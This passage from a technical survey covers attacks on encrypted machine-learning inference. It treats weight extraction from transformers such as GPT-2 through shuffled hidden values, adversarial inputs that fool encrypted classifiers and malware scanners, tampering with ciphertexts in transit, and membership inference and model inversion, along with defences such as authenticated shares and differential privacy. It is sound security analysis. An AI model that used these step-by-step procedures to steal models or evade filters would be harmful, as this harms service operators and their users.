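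The evidence that the leaked values help to train a copy is weaker. Adding them to ordinary training on the service's logits raised the copy's accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points. But with 5,000 queries, the copy reached 74.7% accuracy using values from the service's model and 74.0% using values from an unrelated model, so most of the gain did not come from the leak.

### Why differential privacy does not rescue shuffling

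Biswas and colleagues add a second argument, based on differential privacy (DP). A randomised system M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring inputs D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, someone who sees the output can hardly tell which input produced it. Known theorems show that shuffling many outputs strengthens this guarantee if each output is already somewhat differentially private. In SAFHIRE, the encryption noise is supposed to provide that initial privacy.

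Kim and Lee show that it cannot do so while decryption works correctly. On a grid of whole numbers, an output of 2 reaches the client as a number between 1.5 and 2.5, and an output of 3 as one between 2.5 and 3.5. Let S be the range from 1.5 to 2.5. The decrypted result lands in S with probability 1 for the first output and probability 0 for the second, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ δ. A guarantee with δ = 1 is worthless because every system satisfies it.

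The guarantee would also protect the input rather than the model. It limits how much the outputs of one model can differ between two inputs, but hiding the weights requires limiting how much the outputs of different models can differ on the same input. A service that ignored its input and always returned the same secret weight would have perfect differential privacy for the input, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

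Biswas and colleagues now state their theorem conditionally and say they have not proved that the noise provides the initial privacy. They suggest that the server could add enough extra noise to guarantee it, with some loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee measured that loss by adding noise after every layer. The table gives the size of the noise as a multiple of γ/2, the largest noise that still allows exact decryption.

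| Noise | Models identified, out of 20 | Accuracy of ResNet-20 | Accuracy of ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × | 20 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 × | 1 | 59.0% | 48.9% |
| 5,000 × | 1 | 10.1% | 10.0% |

With noise at 100 times the limit, the models still worked as well as before, and Kim and Lee still identified all of them. Noise strong enough to hide the models' identity also ruined their predictions. A client can also reduce the noise by averaging the results of repeated queries. At 1,000 times the limit, repeating each query five times cut the error in the recovered values from 0.92 to 0.38.

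### Shuffled values in language models

Language models accept only words or parts of words as input, so a client that follows the rules cannot send (1, 0) to a layer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, get around this by sending the same prompt thousands of times. The encrypted arithmetic they studied makes random rounding errors of about 2⁻¹⁸ with the usual settings, so the hidden values differ very slightly from run to run. If one run shows 0.8421, −1.2073 and 0.3155 and the next shows −1.2072, 0.3156 and 0.8421, the client can easily tell which numbers belong together. It then puts all the runs in the same order and solves linear equations for the weights.

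Li, Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, using about 33,000 and 49,000 queries respectively. The copies were poor at first. On a standard text collection, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.11 and its copy 47.92 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). After at most six minutes of further training, the copy reached 21.15. They estimate that the queries would cost less than a dollar, but they use the price of unencrypted inference, and an encrypted service would have to charge much more. They also expect the recovered weights to be less accurate for larger models.

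The client in this attack follows the protocol exactly, so checking its messages would not help. The designers would have to stop showing it the hidden values. It is not always clear which systems reveal these values. Li, Wang and colleagues list Centaur, a 2025 protocol for transformers, among those that reveal shuffled values to the client, while Kim and Lee say it reveals only the final output.

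### Authenticated shares and their cost

The standard repair for protocols that keep the hidden values in shares is to attach a secret tag to each share, so that the client cannot change one without the other. As *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains, the server picks a secret number α, and for every hidden value y the two sides hold shares of both y and αy. In the earlier example, suppose α is 37. To avoid detection, a client that adds 10 to its share of −2 must also add 37 × 10 = 370, or 67 after wrapping around at 101, to its share of the tag. It does not know α, so it has to guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of success. Real protocols use much larger numbers. With a prime near 2⁴⁰, the chance is about one in a trillion.

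The check has to happen before the garbled circuit runs, because oblivious transfer gives the client the circuit inputs it asks for without testing whether they match its share. Muse replaces oblivious transfer with a protocol called conditional disclosure of secrets, which gives the client usable circuit inputs only if the share and its tag match. A client that enters 49 instead of 39 therefore receives no usable inputs.

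Muse was 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that were secure against malicious clients, and it sent 2 to 3.6 times less data. Compared with an equivalent semi-honest protocol, it was 1.7 to 2.2 times slower once the client's input had arrived. The preparation beforehand added more overhead, and Xu and colleagues reported that Muse's overall computation and communication were at least 15 times those of Delphi, a similar semi-honest protocol.

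Later work removed most of this overhead. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a new protocol for the activation functions, which had caused almost all of Muse's communication. SIMC sent 23 to 29 times less data than Muse and ran up to 11.4 times faster. Chandran and colleagues report that it even outperformed the best semi-honest system of the time. SIMC 2.0 was 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC. It writes ReLU(y) as y multiplied by 1 or 0, depending on the sign of y, and uses the garbled circuit only to find the sign, which makes the circuit about two-thirds smaller.

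Overhead is therefore a weak reason for leaving malicious clients out of a design, at least for image classifiers, but new protocols still do so. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) promises not to reveal the model's parameters to the client, but assumes that both sides follow the protocol, as does most earlier work on transformers. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) says that with two-party encrypted inference the client "learns nothing about the weights". For a semi-honest protocol, this is true only if the client follows the protocol, and even then the guarantee covers only what the messages reveal beyond the answers.

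Authenticated shares reduce the leakage to that of an ordinary query service. The client can still choose any input and study the answer, but it can no longer interfere between layers, so it is limited to the slower attacks described in the previous section.

FHE-only inference gets the same result without tags because the client sends its encrypted input and receives only the encrypted answer, so it has no hidden values to shift or put in order. Chen and Fan recommend either this or a single garbled circuit for the whole network as an alternative to authenticated shares. FHE-only inference requires bootstrapping instead of extra rounds of communication, and it needs circuit privacy to keep the returned ciphertext from leaking information. Neither approach prevents extraction by query. Biswas and colleagues compare full encryption, protocols such as Muse and SIMC, and their own design. They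 note that extraction by query works against all of these and is out of scope for each.

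## Adversarial examples against encrypted inference

A client that cannot make the millions of queries needed to copy a model accurately may still be able to fool it with a few hundred. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model misclassifies it, such as a stranger's photograph that a face-recognition system accepts as an administrator's. Finding one takes much less information than copying the model, because the attacker only has to learn how the model behaves near a single input.

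### Searching with the scores

The simplest search uses the model's scores. The attacker changes the input slightly, queries the service, and keeps the change if the score of the true class falls. If the score rises, the attacker tries the opposite change, then moves on to another part of the input.

Suppose a model has three inputs and two classes, and the first class leads the second by 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃. The attacker does not know this formula. The input (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) gives the first class a lead of 1.3, and the attacker works in steps of 0.25:

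1. Raising x₁ increases the lead to 2.05. Lowering it to 0.25 reduces the lead to 0.55, so the attacker keeps the lower value.
2. Raising x₂ to 0.55 reduces the lead to 0.05, and the attacker keeps that too.
3. Raising x₃ increases the lead to 0.30. Lowering it to 0.15 brings the lead to −0.20, and the second class wins.

The search took six queries, including the first. It takes the same number through encryption, because the client decrypts both scores and subtracts one from the other (see the reduction in the section on query attacks).

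An image has thousands of pixels, so the order of the changes matters. SimBA-DCT, a standard attack from 2019, changes wave patterns instead of single pixels and tries them in random order. The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves that range from broad shifts in brightness (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). The Square attack changes square patches at random positions.

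In *RobPI*, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) designed PI-Attack, a variant for encrypted services. It starts with the lowest frequencies and works upwards, on the grounds that changes that fool a model are much more common at low frequencies. It also takes larger steps at the start, with a multiplier that falls from 1.5 towards 0.5 over a cycle of 400 queries.

They tested it on small networks with three convolution blocks, two fully connected layers and a squaring activation function. One classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and another classified photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic disease. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of queries in brackets. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand.

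| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | Retina, untargeted | Retina, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 85.6% (100.1) | 71.6% (301.6) | 64.3% (50.0) | 64.1% (99.1) |
| SimBA-DCT | 78.3% (101.6) | 74.0% (302.4) | 73.3% (51.8) | 51.5% (101.0) |
| PI-Attack, constant step size | 81.3% (103.4) | 81.5% (299.4) | 84.4% (50.5) | 63.3% (102.5) |
| PI-Attack, falling step size | 94.4% (99.8) | 94.2% (201.5) | 89.9% (50.4) | 76.5% (98.5) |

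These results do not support the claim in the abstract of *RobPI* that PI-Attack needs three to eight times fewer queries than current black-box attacks. The largest saving is from 302.4 queries to 201.5, a factor of 1.5, and in the other three columns all the attacks used about the same number. An earlier version of the work, *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2022), reported exactly the same results for the attack but claimed a factor of at least 2.5.

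The averages may not measure how many queries an attack needs. Xue and colleagues stopped each targeted attack after 300 queries and each untargeted one after 100. If three-quarters of the attacks stopped early because they had succeeded, the average should be well below the limit. Instead, nearly every average is close to a round number, including PI-Attack's 201.5, so the figures probably show the number of queries each attack was allowed. PI-Attack's higher success rates are better evidence that it is an improvement, although part of the gain comes from making larger changes. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 test, its changes were about 26% larger than SimBA-DCT's, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

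Xue and colleagues also do not report running the attack on ciphertexts. They explain in an appendix how to run the networks under BFV and on what kind of machine, but they give no encrypted running times. The results therefore seem to come from unencrypted copies of HE-compatible networks. Encryption should change the success rates little, because BFV is exact and would return the same scores if the parameters leave enough room for the noise. However, the results do not show how long an attack on the encrypted networks would take.

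At the speeds given in the section on query attacks, if fooling an encrypted ResNet-20 on one image took 200 queries one after another, the attack would take roughly 22 hours on Njungle and colleagues' system, 33 minutes on NPUFHE and just over two minutes on DuetFHE. DuetFHE also classifies two images at once, so the attacker could test a change and its opposite together. On the slowest of these systems, the million queries of a parameter-recovery attack would take over 12 years. A quota strict enough to prevent copying the model could therefore still leave plenty of queries for finding adversarial examples.

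PI-Attack requires the service to return logits, a condition that Xue and colleagues state. If the service returns only a label, a small change to the input usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. Other attacks need only labels. The attacker can start with an image that the model already puts in the desired wrong class and move it towards the original photograph while the label stays wrong, though this usually takes many more queries. The attacker can also train a copy of the model, search on the copy without any limit, and send the service only the finished image. Adversarial examples often work on several models trained for the same task, so even an imperfect copy may be enough.

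### Are HE-compatible networks harder to fool?

Encrypted services run modified networks, with polynomial activations and often rounded values. In the 2022 version of their paper, Xue and colleagues write that existing attacks do worse on such networks, and that SimBA-DCT's success rate in targeted attacks was about 80% lower than on an ordinary network. But in their results table, SimBA-DCT succeeded in 74% of targeted attacks on the HE-compatible CIFAR-10 network, which is hard to reconcile with an 80% drop because the rate on the ordinary network would have to exceed 100%. The 80% figure may come from a comparison that used fewer queries or other settings.

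Polynomial activations could make a network either more or less sensitive to small changes. *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) cites earlier work that attributes the difficulty of training deep polynomial networks to outputs and gradients that can grow without limit. The slope of ReLU is never more than 1, while the slope of a square grows with the input. If an attacker raises a hidden value from 3 to 3.1, the output of ReLU also rises by 0.1. Squaring the value twice, as two successive layers would, turns 3 into 81 and 3.1 into 92.35, a change of more than 11.

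Repeated squaring shrinks the differences between small values. Squaring 0.2 and 0.3 twice gives 0.0016 and 0.0081, which reduces the difference from 0.1 to 0.0065. Xue and colleagues use this effect to explain why random noise that a server adds to the input as a defence has little influence on the final scores. But the same effect would also weaken an attacker's changes. The difference also grows in proportion to the values, since 0.3 is 1.5 times 0.2 but 0.0081 is about five times 0.0016. If the scores of all the classes shrink together, this proportion matters more than the absolute size of the change.

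A polynomial that replaces ReLU also resembles it only within a limited range. For example, (x + 1)²/4 is a crude approximation of ReLU between −1 and 1, and matches it exactly at both endpoints. At −10, ReLU gives 0 but the polynomial gives 20.25. A client can exploit this by encrypting pixel values far outside the normal range, which push the hidden values beyond the range where the approximation works.

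A server that receives unencrypted images could reject a pixel value of 50 where the maximum is 1. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which is about hardware faults, notes that unencrypted systems can often flag out-of-range numbers, but an FHE server cannot read the underlying values. To limit them, the server would have to compare them under encryption, which takes a lot of computation.

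Rounding blocks only the smallest changes. If a pixel has 16 levels between 0 and 1, adding 0.03 to it has no effect, but adding 0.04 moves it to the next level. In arrangement 1, the client normally does this rounding before encryption, so it knows the levels and can search in whole steps. Rounding also hinders attacks that calculate slopes, but an attack that compares scores after larger steps still works. The CIFAR-10 network that Xue and colleagues attacked used 10 bits, more than the 8 bits per colour of an ordinary image file, so their results are weak evidence about networks with coarse rounding.

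A fair test would require training the same network with ReLU and with polynomial activations, bringing both versions to the same accuracy on ordinary images, and adapting the attacks to each. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026), which chooses polynomial activations automatically for each dataset and model, reports that transformers keep more of their accuracy under polynomial approximation, while convolutional networks lose more as the task gets harder. That ranking is for ordinary inputs, and it could be different for adversarial ones. Until someone runs a fair test, an operator should not assume that an HE-compatible network resists adversarial examples better than the model it replaced.

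### Who is harmed

A patient who alters a scan before sending it to an encrypted diagnosis service receives a wrong diagnosis and harms nobody else. An attack on the service is useful only if another person or system relies on the answer.

*RobPI* gives the example of face login, in which a user without administrator rights looks for a pattern of noise that makes the system recognise them as an administrator. In arrangement 1, this attacker may not need an adversarial example, because they can lie about the result if the system trusts the client's report. The zero-knowledge proof that Kun suggests would prevent the lie, but it would not stop an adversarial example, because the model does return "administrator" and the client's proof is valid.

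If another party decrypts the answer, as in arrangements 2 and 3, the user may learn only whether the login succeeded. An attacker searching for an adversarial image then gets something close to a hard label from each attempt, and the system can lock the account after a few failures. The attacker might avoid both limits by finding the image on another deployment of the same model, such as a trial service that returns scores, and using it for a single login attempt.

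A malware filter is a more natural target. Suppose a company scans email attachments under encryption, so that customers can check files without showing them to anyone. An attacker could open an account, alter a malicious program until the scanner classifies it as harmless, and then email it to other customers. Each recipient's device and the company's server would work correctly, and the scanner would still report the file as harmless. The attacker has less freedom than someone who alters a photograph, because the program must still run, but adding unused data to a file often leaves its behaviour unchanged.

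Fraud detection is harder to attack this way, because the bank holds the key and each test requires a real transaction, which costs money and may draw attention to the card.

Researchers usually require adversarial images to look normal to a person. PI-Attack's targeted changes to CIFAR-10 images had an average size of 4.87. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 values in an image by about 0.09. Limiting the changes makes sense when other people may see the image, but on an encrypted service only the client does. An attacker who controls the input to a face-login system could send a heavily distorted image or an abstract pattern, as long as the model returns the intended name. Success rates measured with small changes therefore probably understate what this attacker could do.

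The limit still applies when other people will see the input. A burglar cannot edit the pixels if a home camera encrypts its own pictures, so the burglar would have to wear or carry something that fools the model, and people nearby might notice it. The malware author also needs recipients who are willing to open the file.

### Altering someone else's input

The attacks described so far start with an input the attacker chose. An attacker might also alter an honest client's data on its way to the model. A 2021 experiment tested this for arrangement 3, in which clients send data over an ordinary connection to a trusted party, which encrypts it and passes it to a cloud. The attacker intercepts the data before encryption. In one example, a bank submits a loan applicant's details, and the attacker changes them slightly so that the model advises against the loan.

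The experiment used small networks modelled on CryptoNets, with square activations, and allowed a maximum change of 0.3 to the input. The accuracy of the MNIST digit classifier fell from 0.971 to 0.081, 0.017 and 0.027 under three standard attacks. The accuracy of a classifier for pictures of clothing fell from 0.884 to between 0.013 and 0.094.

All three methods use gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the model's error. An attacker normally calculates gradients from the weights, so these results do not measure a black-box attack. An interceptor without the weights would first need a copy of the model, or would have to search for effective changes by querying the model. A change of 0.3 is also large if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The interceptor alters the data before it is encrypted, so homomorphic encryption cannot affect the outcome. The experiment mainly confirms that these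 networks are as easy to fool as other undefended ones when the attacker knows the weights.

Encrypting the data on the client's device would prevent the interceptor from reading it, but the interceptor could still change it. In the integer scheme with the key 1001, the client encrypted the digit 3 as 7030. The interceptor can add 4 to this ciphertext and forward 7034. Dividing 7034 by 1001 leaves a remainder of 27, whose last digit is the message, now 7. The interceptor has increased the client's digit by 4 without knowing the key or the original digit.

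Schemes based on learning with errors work the same way. Adding d to the number b = a·s + m + e, which contains the message m and the noise e, gives

b + d = a·s + (m + d) + e

An attacker who adds an encoded change d to the b component of a ciphertext encrypting m gets a valid encryption of m + d, with no more noise than before. With the public key, the attacker can also encrypt d and add the two ciphertexts, which hides the change from anyone who compares the values of b. When a TFHE ciphertext holds a single bit, an attacker can flip the bit by negating the whole ciphertext.

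Cryptographers call this property malleability. It cannot be removed from the scheme, because the server uses the same operations to run the model. *On the (non-)resilience of encrypted controllers to covert attacks* (Binfet, Adamek and Schulze Darup, 2026) describes attempts to build schemes that resist unauthorised additions. These schemes protect only against added values below a threshold, and an attacker can add larger ones.

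An interceptor cannot tailor a change to an image it cannot read, so it needs a single change d that works on many images, which researchers call a universal adversarial perturbation. The three-input model shows why one can exist. The earlier search changed the input by d = (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25). Adding this d to any input lowers the first class's lead by 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.5, so every input with a smaller lead switches to the second class. Deep networks are not linear, but researchers have found universal perturbations for many of them.

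The attacker can prepare d with an ordinary customer account. At each step of the search, the attacker measures the average score over a sample of images, rather than the score of one image, and keeps changes that lower the average. If 100 sample images and 200 steps were enough, the search would take 20,000 queries, or about 1.8 hours at DuetFHE's speed when processing two images at a time. The attacker then adds d to every ciphertext that passes. The attacker must know how the client arranges pixels in a ciphertext, but the client software has to contain that information.

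An attacker who can reach the server's reply can more easily alter the encrypted scores directly. In the sample run of Kun's fraud detector, adding 34 to the encrypted score for "fraud" would raise it from −16.8 to 17.2, above the 16.5 for "legitimate", and the bank would see a verdict of fraud after decryption. The attacker needs no queries and no knowledge of the model. Changing the input is worthwhile mainly when the attacker can reach only the messages sent to the server, or wants scores that still look plausible.

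The attacker can also replace a ciphertext completely. *GuardML* (2024) considers an adversary who encrypts an invented result under the user's public key and sends it in place of the real one. This attacker also needs no knowledge of the model, but cannot influence how the false answer relates to the client's actual data, whereas a universal perturbation leaves most of the image intact.

### Tests of tampering in transit

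No published test seems to add a universal perturbation to an encrypted classifier's input in transit. The algebra leaves little doubt that the addition works, but it is unclear on how many different inputs one perturbation would fool the networks that encrypted services use. The closest experiments come from robotics and work on recovering inputs.

Kwon, Kawase and colleagues (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System*, used two robot arms, one in Atlanta that a person moved by hand and one in Tokyo that copied its movements. They encrypted the signals with ElGamal, an older scheme that allows multiplication but not addition on encrypted data. An ElGamal ciphertext has two parts, and multiplying the second by k multiplies the hidden message by k. An attacker who sets k to −1 for the sideways movement, and also reverses the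 returning signals, can make the distant arm turn the wrong way while the operator sees and feels normal operation. The attack works because the arm's equations of motion are the same in mirror image.

Kwon and colleagues built the tampering into their own control software instead of intercepting the connection, and the arms did not use a neural network. The experiment still shows on real hardware that someone can usefully change encrypted signals without being able to read them.

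Binfet and colleagues study the version with addition. Their attacker adds a disturbance to the encrypted command on its way to a machine, calculates the effect on the machine's sensors, and subtracts that effect from the encrypted readings on the way back, so the readings look normal to the remote controller. This requires only addition if the attacker knows the machine's equations. Otherwise, the attacker can estimate the equations from intercepted ciphertexts and do the whole calculation under encryption, without learning the numbers, if the scheme supports multiplication and other advanced operations. They tested the attacks in simulation.

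Moran and Juvekar (2019), in *Reconstructing Network Inputs with Additive Perturbation Signatures*, did work with a classifier, and used additions to read the hidden input. Their attacker can add any pattern to a secret MNIST digit and have the model classify the result, but learns only whether the winning class has changed. This is plausible when the client's later behaviour depends on the answer. The attack proceeds as follows:

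1. The attacker fixes 100 random patterns.
2. For each one, the attacker finds the smallest multiple that changes the class of the secret digit. The 100 results form a kind of fingerprint.
3. The attacker computes the same fingerprints for known digits and trains a second network to turn fingerprints into pictures.
4. That network converts the secret digit's fingerprint into an image.

The reconstructed images showed the right digit and much of the handwriting, including its slant and stroke width. Moran and Juvekar assumed that the attacker had the model's training images, and they presented the work as a preliminary result on an easy dataset. They described homomorphic encryption as the inspiration for the setting and did not report using ciphertexts.

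Each of the 100 multiples makes the model switch classes, so the experiment also suggests that large enough random additions can fool the classifier. But the attacker used repeated feedback to adjust each multiple to a particular digit, whereas a perturbation for unknown images has to work the first time. Moran and Juvekar's attack also differs from the reaction attacks in the section on security definitions, in which the server sends the client malformed ciphertexts. In their attack, every ciphertext is a valid encryption of an image, so checking that ciphertexts are well formed would not stop it.

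### Authentication

A message authentication code prevents tampering in transit. The client uses a secret key shared with the server to calculate a short tag from the ciphertext. If an interceptor changes 7030 to 7034, the tag no longer matches and the server discards the message. The server tags its reply the same way. Binfet and colleagues object that tags add computation and data to every message, which matters for a controller that exchanges small messages many times a second. A tag of a few dozen bytes is negligible compared with the size of an encrypted image.

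Digital signatures do the same job without a shared secret. In *GuardML*, the sender signs each ciphertext together with a timestamp, and the security proof shows that nobody can substitute another ciphertext without forging a signature. An ordinary secure web connection authenticates data only between its two ends. If a service stores ciphertexts in a queue or passes them through another company's system, an attacker there can alter them undetected unless they carry the client's own tag or signature.

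Research systems, including the one by Njungle and colleagues, often leave this task to whoever deploys them. *EI-DDLGN* (2026), which runs networks made of logic gates under TFHE, excludes malicious deviations from the protocol. *Cerium* (2025), a system for running large encrypted models on several graphics processors, states that FHE keeps data confidential but does not guarantee the integrity of the computation.

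A tag protects the ciphertext only until the server has checked it. A dishonest cloud in arrangement 2 could check the tag, add a universal perturbation, and then run the encrypted model as agreed. To prevent this, the owner has to verify the cloud's work, as *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) argues for FHE services in general. Binfet and colleagues propose a method that combines repeated values, test values and a secret reordering inside the ciphertext, without adding communication.

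Neither authentication nor verification stops a client from submitting its own adversarial example. The client's authentication tag is genuine, and the server's proof correctly shows that the server ran the agreed model on the image it received.

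## What the answers reveal about training data

An encrypted diagnosis service's answers may reveal information about the patients whose scans were used to train its model, even if those patients never use the service. Homomorphic encryption hides a client's scan during the computation, but it doesn't limit what the decrypted answer reveals about that scan or the scans in the training set. *Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen* (2020) makes the same distinction for functional encryption, a related technique in which a special key lets its holder learn the result of one function on encrypted data.

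*Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines two attacks on training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was used to train the model. If the training set consists of cancer patients, learning that a person's record is in it reveals their diagnosis. In model inversion, the attacker tries to produce either a typical example of a class or an actual training record.

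### One query about one person

Models are usually more confident about records they trained on than about new ones. LiRA, a 2022 attack that researchers often use as a benchmark, exploits the difference as follows:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the training set and trains many models on it, some with the target record and some without. Researchers call these shadow models.
2. The attacker notes how far the correct class leads the others when each shadow model classifies the target record.
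3. The attacker sends the record to the real service and checks which group its answer resembles.

Suppose the correct class leads by an average of 8 in shadow models trained on a patient's scan and 5 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The service returns scores with a lead of 7.5. If the leads are normally distributed, a lead of 7.5 is e³, or about 20, times as likely from a model trained on the scan. An attacker who started out 50% sure that the service's model was trained on the scan should now be 95% sure.

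Only the third step uses the service, and it can take a single query. Even at the 403 seconds per image that Njungle and colleagues reported for ResNet-20, that query takes less than seven minutes. The slow responses and quotas that hinder model extraction therefore do little to prevent this attack. The attack is more difficult if the service returns only hard labels, but the attacker can still estimate the model's confidence by measuring how much the scan must change before the label changes.

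### A result near chance

The 2021 experiment that tested adversarial examples on CryptoNets-style networks also tested membership inference. The attacker in this test was a party that had helped train the model, rather than a client, and knew its architecture and parameters. The experimenters used an older method, from 2017, which also trains shadow models but then trains a classifier to separate members from non-members by their outputs. On new data, its precision and recall were close to 0.5, about the same as guessing. Using more shadow models did not help, nor did cutting the target model's training data to make it memorise more.

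The experimenters concluded that HE-based models resist membership inference because they lack softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Softmax requires division, which the usual HE schemes lack. Without softmax, the scores have no fixed range, so one shadow model's outputs may look quite unlike another's.

An attacker who decrypts the logits can apply softmax afterwards. The logits 4, 1 and 0 become the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 whether the server or the attacker does the calculation. Logits contain at least as much information as the probabilities, and the membership-inference attack LiRA converts probabilities back into values close to logits before comparing them.

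A more likely explanation is that the networks had memorised little. The MNIST network correctly classified 97.1% of test images and 99.9% of images apparently from its training data. An attacker who guessed that an image was in the training data whenever the network classified it correctly would be right for 99.9% of training images and 2.9% of other images, or 51.4% on average. A better attack might have been more accurate, but probably not by much.

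Average accuracy can also hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. It correctly identifies 50 members, wrongly flags one non-member, and guesses at random for everyone else. Its accuracy is only 51.2%, but it has exposed 50 people with 98% certainty. Researchers now therefore report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few non-members, such as 1% or less. The 2021 results don't include this figure, so they are weak evidence of protection. Running LiRA on the same networks would be a much better test.

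### Searching for a face

The simplest black-box model inversion resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the attacker starts with an arbitrary image and tries to make one class score as high as possible. Suppose a face-recognition model describes each face by two numbers and gives the class "Ana" the score 1 − (x₁ − 0.8)² − (x₂ − 0.3)². The attacker knows the name but not the formula, and moves in steps of 0.1:

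- The starting point (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.87.
- Raising x₁ to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 gives 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96. At 0.9 the score falls, so the attacker returns to 0.8.
- Raising x₂ to 0.6 lowers the score. Lowering it to 0.4 and 0.3 gives 0.99 and 1.00, and at 0.2 the score falls again.

After nine queries the attacker has (0.8, 0.3), the model's representation of Ana. A real image takes far more queries. For a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker needs about 3,072 queries at each step of the search to estimate the effect of every value. Each step would take 17 minutes at the speed of DuetFHE, the fastest encrypted ResNet-20 in the section on query attacks.

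What the attacker learns depends on the class. If all the training photographs of a class show one person, the result may resemble that person's face. If the class is the digit 7, the result may be a blend of thousands of handwritten sevens that matches none of them. With deep networks, the search can also end in noise that scores highly. Attackers avoid this by searching only among images a generator network can produce, but some of the realistic detail then comes from the generator's training data rather than from the model under attack.

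### Recovering the input behind a set of scores

The other privacy test in the 2021 experiment used a generator to reconstruct images from the classifier's scores. The attacker takes images similar to the training data, gets the classifier's scores for each one, and trains the generator to recover the image from those scores. The trained generator then produces a reconstruction of a new image from its scores.

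The experimenters fed the reconstructions back into the classifiers, which correctly classified 94.5% of the MNIST reconstructions, compared with 99.9% of the original images. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the figures were 83.2% and 94.1%. This test is easy to pass, because a generator that drew the same standard 7 whenever 7 scored highest would do well. The experimenters also measured structural similarity, on which identical images score 1, and reported averages of 0.998 for MNIST and 0.972 for Fashion-MNIST. These averages are better evidence that the reconstructions resembled the particular originals, although some digits changed shape and the clothing lost its details.

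The attack recovers the input behind a given set of scores, a problem that Moran and Juvekar treat as separate from recovering training data and less studied. The experimenters presented it as a way for any client to reveal sensitive training data, but it does not do that. The generator needs the scores of the image it reconstructs, and a client has scores only for images it submitted itself. To get the scores of a training record, the client would already need to have the record. The test images may well have come from the training set, but the method does not depend on that.

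The attack is useful to someone who sees another client's scores but not the input. In arrangement 1, this could be a server that receives the client's raw logits. *A Pervasive, Efficient and Private Future* (2024) considers an attacker who compromises the cloud and tries to rebuild a user's data from the prediction and the model. In one of its protocols, secure hardware decrypts the prediction and re-encrypts it under the receiving analyst's key, so only the analyst sees it, not the cloud. The analyst could use a generator if the prediction includes scores. If it contains only a hard label from ten classes, a generator that always draws the same picture for a given label could produce only ten pictures.

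### Classifiers trained on ten images

Attackers reconstruct actual training records most successfully when there are few of them. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, attacked classifiers made by transfer learning. In transfer learning, the owner freezes a network already trained on a large dataset and trains only a new final layer or two on a small private dataset. The frozen part contains nothing about the private data, so all traces of it are in the new layers' weights.

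The first attack is white-box. The attacker knows the new weights, the training method, the number of private images and the kind of data they came from, but none of the images. The attacker trains 2.56 million shadow classifiers, each on its own small set of images, and then trains a network that takes a classifier's weights and reconstructs one of that classifier's training images. Training this network took up to 72 hours on one consumer graphics card.

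A reconstruction can match a training face by chance. Suppose an attacker ignores the weights and always submits the same typical face, which is close enough to 5% of all faces to count as a match. Against a training set of 40 faces, this face matches at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, although the attacker has learned nothing. Maciazek and Allison therefore also measure how often a reconstruction matches an unrelated training set, and make the standard for a match strict enough that this happens only 1% of the time. The table gives the success rates under that standard.

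| Private data | 10 training images | 40 training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA faces | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The attack is only about four or five times as good as chance with 40 images, but it is a serious threat with ten. A company training a classifier to recognize a rare disease could easily have that few.

A client of an encrypted service doesn't have the model's weights but may be able to recover them. The CIFAR-10 classifier uses EfficientNet-B0, a standard network that passes 1,280 features to its final layer. If the client has a copy of the frozen part and the service returns precise logits, the client can recover the new layer from 1,281 suitable queries by solving the linear equations used earlier for model extraction. The rest of the attack runs on the client's own computer. Maciazek and Allison added their own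 black-box attack in the October 2025 revision of their paper, *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption*.

### Differential privacy in training

The standard defence is to train the model with differential privacy (DP), which limits how much any one record can influence the result. The inequality is the one from the section on leaky protocols, but D and D′ are now training sets that differ in one record, and A is a training procedure that makes some random choices. For every set S of possible models,

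Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose a clinic's model is a single bit, which ordinary training would set to 1 if Ana's record is in the data and to 0 otherwise. The clinic flips the bit with probability 1/4 before using it. The model is then 1 with probability 3/4 if Ana's record is in the data and 1/4 otherwise. The ratio is 3, so training is differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. An attacker who initially thought both possibilities equally likely and sees a 1 can be only 75% sure that Ana was a patient.

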